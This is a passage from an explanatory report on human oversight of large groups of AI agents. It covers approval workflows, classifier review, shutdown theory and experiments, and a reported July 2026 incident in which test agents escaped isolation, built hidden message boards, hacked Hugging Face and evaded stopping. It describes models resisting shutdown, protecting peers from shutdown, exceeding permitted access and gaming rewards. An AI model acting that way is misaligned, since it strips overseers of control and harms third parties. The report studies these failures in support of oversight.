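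*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats supervising hundreds of agents as a matter of choosing which ones to scrutinize. The usual method is to sort by risk. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. It classifies each action by how much damage it could do and whether anyone could undo it. If sorting reduced the retailer's reviews from 300 an hour to 60, two people could do the work.

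How much review work sorting saves depends on the agents as well as the rules. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 percent reliability, one system needed people to review 39.2 percent of its work, while the second needed them to review 29.6 percent. A buyer who compared only accuracy would miss this difference in staffing.

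Sorting fails when the software puts a dangerous action in the wrong category, or when the danger lies in a combination of actions. For example, each of the 40 fan orders would count as low-risk. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a remedy, a review screen that shows what the pending action would complete when combined with earlier ones. For the fortieth order, it could show the director that the purchase would bring spending on fans to $320,000. The screen was associated with fewer unsafe approvals and faster decisions than a log containing the same evidence, but the sample was too small to be sure about the approvals.

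Asking users about fewer actions also doesn't guarantee that they will review each one more carefully. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which users wrote rules that allowed some kinds of action, forbade others and required the agent to ask about the rest. These rules blocked less overreach (actions beyond what the task required) than asking about every action did. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules, users had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 had run automatically.

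Random sampling avoids the need to predict which actions are dangerous, but it rarely catches one in time. If 3 of the 30,000 actions in an hour are harmful and people check 300 at random, they will find a harmful one about once every 33 hours. Sampling is more useful for estimating how common faults are. Even then, if 300 checks find no faults, people can be 95 percent confident only that the fault rate is below about 1 percent, which could still mean almost 300 faulty actions an hour.

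For work that agents have finished, Reid and colleagues recommend sampling whole tasks and asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened. This can reveal a missed handover between agents that reviewers would not see by checking actions one at a time.

A person can also review the plan before the agents start. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of requests for individual actions. Users engage more with plans, although many may reject a plan because they want something different, not because they have spotted a danger. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that lets people inspect the plan of a group of agents and change it in words or by editing its structure. In a user study, people combined both methods and had to weigh effort against control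 and risk.

The director could reasonably read nine team plans each morning. But a plan to "prepare for the heatwave" may look sensible and leave out that 40 workers will each order fans. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as an accurate guide to what the agent would do. The harness therefore needs to enforce the plan's limits, for example by requiring a new approval once the team has spent its fan budget.

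### Slowing the agents and testing the reviewers

If reviewers can't keep up, the retailer can slow the agents. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable workload for each reviewer and measuring how quickly they decide, how often they overrule an agent and how long requests wait. When the workload exceeds the limit, the system delays actions, pauses low-priority agents or brings in more reviewers.

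For example, five reviewers who are busy 70 percent of the time can examine 105 actions an hour. If 1 percent of actions need review, the system must be limited to 10,500 actions an hour, about a third of its normal rate. The retailer would then see how much proper review slows the system, instead of keeping the normal rate and getting careless approvals.

The earlier studies of operators who were busy more than 70 percent of the time support a ceiling but don't establish what it should be for reviewing AI agents. A simple count also gives a complicated contract the same weight as an order for a box of pens. The ceiling may encourage careless approvals if managers blame reviewers for slowing the business. Mitchell and colleagues advise against judging reviewers by how much they get through.

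Planted errors test whether reviewers are paying attention. The retailer could occasionally insert a fake order with an obvious fault and record whether anyone refuses it. Anthropic's experiment did this and revealed a weakness that the 97 percent approval rate alone could not have shown. Reid and colleagues also suggest reusing past cases that experts have examined without time pressure, then comparing the experts' answers with what reviewers catch at normal speed.

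A few planted errors can't measure an individual reviewer's detection rate precisely. A reviewer who catches 15 out of 20 could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from about 50 to 90 percent. Planted errors also test only for faults that somebody has thought of, and reviewers may learn to recognise the fakes. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could use against staff. The retailer must also make sure that approving a fake order doesn't send it to a supplier.

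### Adding layers of supervisors

Companies deal with the limits of human attention by adding managers. If each of the 46 supervisors from the fan-out calculation oversaw 11 agents, and each senior supervisor oversaw up to 11 supervisors, the retailer would need five senior supervisors and one person above them. But each level adds delay, and the top person sees summaries of summaries. If the 40 fan orders were spread across several supervisors, each might see only a few and report nothing unusual.

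A second reviewer can check the same decision instead. If two people each caught 13.6 percent of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch 25 percent. In practice they may overlook the same things, and each may rely on the other to be careful. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* cites research by DORA, a programme that studies software delivery. The research found that approval by an outside board slowed delivery without reducing the share of software changes that failed. A second reviewer is more likely to help if she knows things the first does not, as an accountant might when checking a buyer's orders against the budget.

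### AI-assisted review

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many Claude Code users. In this mode, a classifier reviews each action instead of the user and blocks those it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline as sessions grew longer.

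In the same results, the testers would have added little to the classifier. They refused only six (about 5 percent) of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed, compared with about 15 percent of those it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. Some commands were apparently harder for both, so a person backing up an automated check may be least reliable where the check fails.

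Mistakes can overlap even more when one language model reviews another. Kim and colleagues found that two models often give the same wrong answer, which suggests that a reviewing model may accept an error because it would have made the same one. Reid and colleagues add that a reviewing model may be too agreeable towards the system it reviews, and that training an agent on the reviewer's scores can teach it to exploit the reviewer's weaknesses. The retailer could use a reviewer from another developer, but should still test how often the two models fail on the same cases. Fixed checks, such as comparing an order with the budget, don't share a language model's mistakes.

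Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack the classifier with artificial examples. After improvements, the share of examples the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. The examples were deliberately difficult, so these figures don't estimate how often it would miss dangerous commands in ordinary use. The experiment with the testers compared only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier would block harmless ones.

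AI can also help people review agents' logs by searching and summarising them, as Reid and colleagues recommend. This lets one person cover more agents, but that person sees only what the summaries include. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing summaries with the raw records to find where an agent's account differs from what it did.

### Autonomy granted step by step

The 2026 Singapore Consensus combines several of these methods in its principle on human oversight. Because people can't approve every action in a long task, it recommends that they make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, and use monitoring, batch review and AI assistance for the rest. Organisations can relax the approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, an approach called graduated autonomy.

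The retailer might start by approving every order from a new worker, then only orders above $1,000, and later only those above $10,000, returning to a lower limit after a serious mistake. This is a sensible way to introduce agents, but showing that failures are rare enough takes a lot of evidence. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one action in 10,000 is harmful, people would have to examine about 30,000 actions without finding a harmful one, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes per action.

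The evidence also becomes outdated, because a new model, a new tool or an unusual event such as a heatwave can make an agent behave differently. A good record for each agent also doesn't establish that the group is safe. Approvals by tired reviewers may reflect their fatigue rather than the agent's reliability. The retailer should therefore promote agents based on outcomes and on reviews by people with enough time, and tighten the limits again whenever it changes the model.

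### Fewer approvals or better ones?

One argument for fewer approval requests is that people turn them off when software asks too often. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of Claude Code users have at least once switched off permission checks or told the product to stop asking about certain commands, and 25 percent of interactive sessions start with the checks off. An automated check would cover these users when they would otherwise have no check at all. Vorwerck (2026) adds in the Anthropic article *Running auto mode in production* that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

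Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained an action that a model graded as seriously harmful and that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result but is weaker evidence, because users chose the mode themselves and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

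The case for keeping approvals is strongest where a mistake can't be reversed, such as when a worker discloses a rival's confidential price. In the experiment with user-written rules, asking about every action gave better protection than asking selectively. The low detection rates were measured with particular kinds of prompts, and people might do better with fewer requests that explain the consequences. Removing approvals altogether would leave overseers with even less of the practice they need.

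The evidence favours automated checks for routine, reversible work such as looking up stock or editing a draft, but it doesn't justify removing people from decisions about large payments or confidential data. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a business runs on. The retailer could automatically check all 30,000 actions an hour, review the nine team plans each morning, and require a person's approval for anything expensive or irreversible. If reviewers received more approval requests than they could consider carefully, the agents would have to wait.

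## Will agents obey an order to stop?

When a reviewer notices a problem, the quickest response is often to tell the agent to stop, but this works only if the agent complies. Theorists have argued since at least 2008 that a capable agent might have reasons not to comply, and researchers have later tested whether language models obey orders to stop.

### Why an agent might avoid shutdown

The usual argument that an agent might resist shutdown is that it chooses actions that advance its goal, and it can't advance any goal after it is shut down. This doesn't assume that the agent fears death. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't fetch it if it is dead. Similarly, a worker whose only goal is to fill its warehouse has a reason to keep running until the fans arrive.

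In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that this reasoning needs further premises. An agent may have several goals, and if one of them is to respect people's wishes, obeying may serve its goals as a whole better than finishing the job. His example is a dog that would rather eat something it finds on a walk but drops it when asked, because it prefers eating only as long as nobody objects. How an agent weighs such goals depends on its training, so we can't tell from the general argument whether a particular agent will resist.

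*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Krakovna and Kramar, gives a mathematical reason to worry that an agent may avoid shutdown in situations it did not meet in training. Suppose the agent has learned a rule for scoring outcomes that favours shutdown in such a situation. Swapping two of the scores gives another rule that fits the training equally well but favours carrying on, provided the agent gives enough weight to the distant future. If there are many ways to carry on, most of the rules that fit the training favour carrying on.

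Thorstad objects that this matters only if training is equally likely to produce each of these rules. In practice, models generalise from similar cases. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if its training included no albino snakes. The objection is convincing, but it leaves open how well models generalise from the stop orders they have seen to those they haven't.

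### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would do better to leave its off switch working. Its model has one robot and one person. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it act or switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know exactly how much the action is worth to her.

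Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. She knows which, and the robot doesn't. Switching off is worth 0. The robot's options are then worth:

- acting without asking: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for a person who never errs: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting for that decision is never worse than the alternatives, because the person stops the action only when it would do harm. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

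Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision at rate e, whether the action is good or bad. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e:

waiting = 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 only if e is below one third. If the person errs more often, the robot does better by acting without asking, even though its only goal is to serve her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch. Their model differs in that the person errs mostly when little is at stake, but the trade-off is the same.

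The type of error the reviewer makes also matters. If she is tired and approves everything, waiting is worth 4, the same as acting alone. The robot then has no reason to bypass her, although her approval no longer protects anyone. But if she stops every bad action and also refuses more than half of the good ones, the robot has a reason to bypass her.

The result depends on several assumptions. The robot's goal must be to benefit the person, because an agent with another goal gains nothing from her judgement. She must also understand the action. Even a careful purchasing director may misjudge one fan order if she can't see the other 39. Finally, waiting must not reduce the payoff. If the delay reduces it by 1, waiting is worth 7 − 12e, and the person's error rate has to be below one quarter.

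The robot's probabilities must also be right. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this assumption explicit, since chance draws the action's value from a distribution that both players know. If the robot wrongly believes that the action is good with probability 0.99, it will wait only for a person who errs less than about 2 percent of the time. If she errs 10 percent of the time, the robot acts alone and gets an expected value of 4, instead of the 6.8 it would have got by waiting.

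This is the most serious objection to relying on the game, because people particularly need to stop an overconfident agent. Even a well-calibrated agent has less reason to wait as it becomes more certain of what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should make machines appropriately uncertain about their objectives. Their proof doesn't show how to do that for a language model.

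### Which learning rules ignore interruptions

An agent trained by reinforcement learning may learn to avoid interruptions without reasoning about an off switch. It tries actions and uses the rewards it receives to estimate how much reward each action leads to. If people often interrupt it in one place, it receives less reward there and may learn to stay away.

Orseau and Armstrong addressed this in 2016 with the concept of safe interruptibility. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) summarises it as requiring that interruptions during training not change the value of the policy the agent eventually learns. If the interruptions stopped, the agent would behave as well as if it had never been interrupted.

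Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 by crossing a yard and 7 by taking a detour. Staff halt it in the yard half the time, and it earns nothing for those trips. What it learns depends on how it updates its estimates:

- Q-learning rates the step into the yard by the best action available from there, whatever the robot actually did next. The estimate stays at 10, so the robot keeps crossing.
- SARSA, another standard method, uses the action that actually followed, including forced halts. The estimate falls towards 5, and the robot learns to take the detour, where nobody stops it.
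- A modified SARSA uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy, without the interruptions. The estimate returns to 10.

The guarantee holds only if the robot can still try every action often enough. If staff halted it every time it entered the yard, it would never learn that crossing is worth 10. The proofs therefore assume that interruptions sometimes fail early in training and become more reliable over time.

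A safely interruptible robot also doesn't learn from being interrupted. If staff stop it because the yard is dangerous, it will enter the yard again the next day unless they change its reward or block the route.

### When one agent's interruption teaches another

El Mhamdi and colleagues show that this protection can fail in a group. In their example, two self-driving cars follow each other along a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, while Bob, in the car behind, never intervenes. Adam doesn't brake when Bob's car is very close, because he is afraid of a collision. Both cars earn rewards for speed, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely, which incurs a small penalty but keeps Adam from braking. Adam can still brake, but he may be too afraid to do so on a snowy road.

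The original definition of safe interruptibility compares an agent's policy with the best possible one, but in a group, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility by two conditions. Agents must still be able to try every action in every situation any number of times, and interruptions must not change how agents update their estimates.

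Whether a group meets these conditions depends on what each agent observes. Suppose two warehouse robots each get a reward of 10 for lifting a crate together, while a robot that sorts parcels alone gets 7. Staff halt the first robot in half of their attempts, and the second then gets nothing.

If the second robot is an independent learner, it records only its own actions, so its estimate for lifting falls to 5 and it switches to parcels, although nobody has ever interrupted it. A joint-action learner records what both robots did. It keeps separate estimates of 10 for lifting together and 0 for lifting while the other robot stands still, so the halts don't distort either figure.

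El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that joint-action learners meet their definition if the learning rule is neutral. A rule is neutral if it doesn't use the interruptions directly and if, once everyone's actions are known, what an agent experiences doesn't depend on the interruptions. Q-learning is neutral, but ordinary SARSA isn't. Independent learners can fail to meet the definition even with a neutral rule in a game with only one situation.

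Their remedy for independent learners is to signal every interruption and delete the affected experiences before the agents learn from them. The second robot would then learn only from uninterrupted lifts, and its estimate would stay at 10. Every agent would have to detect when someone has interrupted another, which may be difficult if different teams run the agents. The remedy also gives some protection against sabotage, since a malicious operator could otherwise use interruptions to teach other people's agents dangerous behaviour.

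### How far the theorems apply to language-model agents

These proofs assume a finite number of situations and actions, a full view of the current situation and unlimited time to try everything. A purchasing agent that reads e-mail meets none of these conditions. Like most language-model agents, it also doesn't learn by reinforcement while it works, because the retailer runs a model that its developer has already trained. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that the question of how to treat interruptions arises during training, not when a trained policy is in use. We therefore can't use the theorems to predict whether a deployed worker will obey the director.

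If a developer counts every interrupted task as a failure during training, the training may favour behaviour that makes interruptions less likely. Deleting interrupted tasks from the training data would resemble the remedy for independent learners, but the model would then get no practice in stopping. Thorstad supports giving models ample experience of shutdown requests during training.

An agent can also respond to past interruptions without any change to the model. If a shared file records that the director stopped a worker after a large fan order, other workers may read it and split their orders into smaller ones. The theorems cover learned estimates but not notes like these, so the retailer would have to check what its agents write about earlier stops.

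### Training agents to be indifferent to when they stop

Another proposal, developed by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, is to train agents to have no preference about how long they run. Such an agent may prefer one way of spending an hour to another, but it doesn't prefer a two-hour run to a one-hour run, so it has nothing to gain from delaying its shutdown.

Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested this in gridworlds, simple games in which an agent moves around a grid collecting coins and can press a button to postpone the end. They scored each agent on two measures. Usefulness is the share of the available coins it collects, given how long the game turned out to last. Neutrality measures how evenly it chooses between lengths:

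neutrality = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the probability that the agent chooses each length. With two lengths, an agent that chooses both equally often scores 1, one that chooses the longer game 90 percent of the time scores 0.47, and one that always chooses the same length scores 0. The training reward shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same length. Agents trained this way came close to the maximum on both measures.

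Thorstad's main objection is that neutral agents collect less reward. If the short game offers one coin and the long game ten, an ordinary agent always postpones the end and collects ten, while a neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 5.5. The loss grows as the longer game offers more coins. The neutral agent still scores full marks for usefulness, but Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning.

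A purchasing agent often has good reasons to run for longer, such as waiting for a cheaper quote, so the retailer would want it to be indifferent to shutdown but not to how long it runs in general. The gridworld results don't establish whether training can produce the first kind of indifference without the second. Even an agent that is indifferent to shutdown may still ignore a stop order if it misunderstands it.

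### How often current models keep working

In *ShutdownMod*, the broadest test of current models, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop orders into records of software tasks already under way and noted what each model did next. They used 100 tasks from two standard benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 real conversations between developers and coding agents. Seven models each received six kinds of order at ten points in every task or conversation, for a total of 63,000 tests.

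Each model could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from an authorised operator. Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent in the real conversations. Biyani and colleagues also ran the benchmark tasks without the signature check. In another test, they placed false stop orders in files and query results that the agents read while working. The correct response was to continue. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

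| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Stopped for a false order (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without the check, a model that readily obeys real orders may also obey false ones, and an outsider could use this to halt the retailer's purchasing. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the false orders but also 23 percent of the real ones. With the check, it obeyed every real order on this benchmark. Giving agents a way to verify an order therefore seems worthwhile, although it doesn't guarantee compliance. In the real conversations, 61 percent of the failures came after the model had confirmed the order was genuine.

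Even a low failure rate matters in a large group. If each of the retailer's 500 agents had a 0.3 percent chance of ignoring an order, independently of the others, the chance that at least one carried on would be about 78 percent. If each had a 3.6 percent chance, about 18 agents would carry on. In practice, agents that run on the same model would often fail together.

The director couldn't rely on agents to announce a refusal either. On the benchmarks, most models that failed to comply issued the next command for the task. Software that looked only for explicit refusals would miss most of these cases.

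Biyani and colleagues recorded only the model's reply and blocked any further work on the benchmark tasks, so a reply agreeing to stop doesn't show that a real agent would have shut down for good. They also didn't test whether an agent would try to prevent someone from giving the order. All the tasks involved software, and purchasing agents might behave differently.

### What contrived experiments show

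Other researchers give models a chance to interfere with a shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. The models were solving a series of maths problems and learned partway through that continuing would trigger their shutdown. According to Thorstad, three of them (OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials when nobody had told them to allow it.

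Two studies from 2026 examined whether models protect one another from shutdown. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models a task that would lead to another model's shutdown, and all seven took steps to preserve the other model. According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), a study from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford found that agents working together interfered with a partner's shutdown in 38.3 percent of runs across 17 models, compared with 8.4 percent in control runs.

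These experiments show that models can behave this way without special training, but not how often it would happen at the retailer, because the researchers chose the situations to make interference possible and noticeable. Small changes to those situations also had large effects. In the Stuttgart and Oxford study, giving the agents an unrelated task almost eliminated interference, and presenting shutdown as routine reduced it considerably. The retailer's workers always have a task, so 38.3 percent is probably far too high an estimate for them. But the rate rose again when the task itself triggered the shutdown, so the risk may be greater for an agent whose job is to stop others.

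Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each record came from an evaluation. With a stop order added, the average was 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for real conversations. The real conversations were about as convincing as genuine records of everyday use, which scored 0.81. The tested models still failed to comply in 1.4 percent of the real conversations, so artificial settings alone are less likely to explain the failures.

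### Self-preservation, unfinished work or confusion?

Researchers disagree about why models carry on after being told to stop. The models may be trying to preserve themselves or other models, or they may be putting the task first. They may also not understand that they should stop, or they may doubt that the order is genuine. These explanations call for different remedies, since clearer wording can correct a misunderstanding but may do little against an agent that is trying to stay running.

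The maths experiment mostly supports the second and third explanations. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 percent of trials. Grok 4 resisted in only 2 percent when told that this instruction took priority over all others. Oddly, models were more likely to obey the instruction when it came from the user than when it was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions.

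Thorstad reports that in 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind eliminated resistance to shutdown in three models by explaining exactly how to comply. The resistance also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more in that case.

The Stuttgart and Oxford result is harder to explain this way, because the agents had no task beyond exploring their surroundings. They interfered more when the shutdown seemed permanent, and less when the agent to be shut down was a stranger. Telling them not to interfere reduced their interference only partly. These findings could reflect an inclination to protect a partner or, less directly, the tendency of a model with nothing else to do to continue a dramatic situation the way stories about AI often do. The effect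 of an unrelated task favours the second explanation but doesn't exclude the first.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's judgement about replacing one system with a better one changes when the model itself would be replaced. Most models showed this bias, especially when the replacement was only slightly better. The lowest rate was 3.5 percent, for a Claude Sonnet model that also performed well on a test of scientific knowledge, so greater ability doesn't make the bias unavoidable. The test measures only stated judgements, and a biased answer doesn't establish that a model would resist an actual order.

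Models gave different reasons for not complying with an order to stop, and sometimes gave none. On Terminal-Bench, models called the order suspicious in 39 percent of the non-compliant replies and put the task first in 22 percent. On SWE-bench, they gave no reason in 52 percent. When a message told Kimi K3 to stop because it had nearly used up its budget, it replied, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Another model sorted these replies into categories, and the reason a model states may not be the real cause.

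The effect of different orders is better evidence. In the tests with a signature check, the models were most likely to comply on all three sets of tasks when the message said that the team had cancelled the task. The unfinished-work explanation predicts this, because cancelling the task removes the reason to continue. The director should therefore remove the job from the plan and also tell the worker that it is cancelled.

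Thorstad argues that the maths experiment is weak evidence for wider fears about shutdown, because it used one task and involved no serious harm, and only one model still showed substantial resistance after a clear instruction. Biyani and colleagues have since found non-compliance across 150 tasks and conversations, so the evidence no longer comes from a single experiment. Their results suggest that unfinished work and doubts about authority are common causes, but don't rule out self-preservation in some models.

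### Which stops need the agent's cooperation

A typed instruction to stop works only if the model follows it. The same is true of a request to finish safely, cancel orders or confirm that the agent has stopped.

The director can end a worker's program, revoke its login, let its lease expire or cut it off from its model without the worker's agreement, because software outside the worker enforces these measures. But if the worker's permissions let it issue its own credentials, change the gateway's rules or restart programs, the retailer is again relying on the worker not to use those powers. The retailer should therefore keep the stop controls on an account that no agent can access.

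The same applies to an agent that supervises others. Terminating a worker doesn't require the worker's cooperation, but it does require the supervising agent's if that agent has to give the command. The experiments on models protecting one another suggest that the retailer should not depend on the supervising agent's cooperation. That agent can recommend a shutdown, but a person or a simple program with fixed rules should be able to carry it out without the agent.

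## What happened when OpenAI had to stop its agents in July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not notice the intrusion while it was happening. It identified its own agents as the cause on 20 July, then took another nine days to find and shut down the last known copy of the models involved.

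OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members carried it out with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

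About 95 percent of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards that its products have, to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that using ChatGPT's harness and system prompt in this test can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often commercial agents would attack infrastructure, but better evidence of how well a company can notice and stop a large group of agents.

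### Warnings before the intrusion

The dates come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. On 12 May, an agent asked others for a missing file by leaving a message on a shared service that agents could install software from. Other agents found such messages and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

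On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using the service as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The report doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that hacking looks normal in a test of hacking ability, so staff had to judge whether the agents were attacking the right target.

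The agents' heavy use of the service made it fail late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and then rebuilt the service without the known weakness. The rebuild happened to erase the message board. The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

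OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The first agents in METR's records started at about 21:00 UTC, and about three hours later, at 00:06, an agent reached the internet again. By the next afternoon the agents had a new message board. The repairs had closed one route through the service, but the agents found others. The research model had also been in training while the first board existed, and in some training tasks it had earned rewards by probing systems it was not supposed to access.

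### An intrusion that OpenAI did not see

Early on 11 July, agents obtained confidential data from one of Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds more joined the attack that day. By 13 July they had run their own commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including several of the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that an outside process ended them. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so the stop can't have been a response to it. Activity fell sharply afterwards, although METR thinks this was partly because the agents were not finding what they wanted. The remaining agents still collected more credentials that afternoon and downloaded source code the following night.

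Hugging Face ended the intrusion on 13 July by locking the agents out. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, to have the agents removed from a customer's system that they were using as a base. Some agents mistook the lockout for a temporary fault and waited for access to return. Hugging Face could block the agents from its own systems, but only OpenAI could shut the agents down.

None of the agents alerted a person. METR searched about 1,300 records and found between three and six agents that considered doing so, but none that tried. A few refused to join the attack. The agents also developed their own commands for stopping one another, such as "HOLD" and "VETO". One agent asked the others whether it could e-mail the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first complied. The commands didn't always work, and no person was monitoring the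 board where the agents used them.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate, because OpenAI learned of its agents' role only a week after the breach.

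### Five and a half hours on 19 July

On 19 July agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. Some ran on a second internal model, which had not been part of the attack on Hugging Face. They found material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI's timeline for that day, in UTC, includes these events:

- 12:03: a security tool raises an alert about unusual activity involving the shared service's login permissions.
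- 14:43: agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool itself.
- 15:59: agents gain full control of a machine outside their test environment.
- 16:48: an agent creates a new administrator account.
- 17:37: responders begin stopping the active ExploitGym runs.

The alert did not show which agents were responsible. Responders connected it to ExploitGym only later, so for part of this time they may not have known what to stop. They deleted the new administrator account at 00:55 on 20 July, about eight hours after the agent created it.

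Later on 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after its own breach, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

### How the response widened

The table matches each of OpenAI's measures to a scope.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Scope | What remained open |
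|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 July | Took the shared service offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it | A shared channel and all holders of a credential | Other weaknesses in the service, and the model itself |
| 19 July | Began stopping active ExploitGym runs | All agents on one task | New runs, and accounts and programs the agents had created |
| 20 July, first hours | Ended six pods that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts | Individual programs, a shared channel and certain credentials | New runs, and routes to the internet |
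| 20 July, later | Blocked the evaluation completely and denied outbound network access | One task, and the network of the research environment | The same models in other work |
| By 23 July | Shut down work involving the model family and locked its weights | All known copies of a model family | Related work, derived models and an overlooked copy |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and inference for the main model and models derived from it | One model and its descendants | The overlooked copy |
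| 29 July | Found another checkpoint and shut it down | One copy | Nothing further that OpenAI has reported |

A pod is a unit in which a cloud system runs programs. The repositories were storage areas that the agents used for messages. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and a checkpoint is a saved version of them. Inference means running the trained model.

None of these measures relied on the agents obeying an order, but it was difficult to find everything that had to stop. Removing the agents' accounts and message board was urgent, but new agents on the same model could have built replacements. METR found that a later group had rediscovered the July message board after the first group's activity declined. Blocking the evaluation prevented new agents from starting that task, but didn't affect the same model elsewhere in the company.

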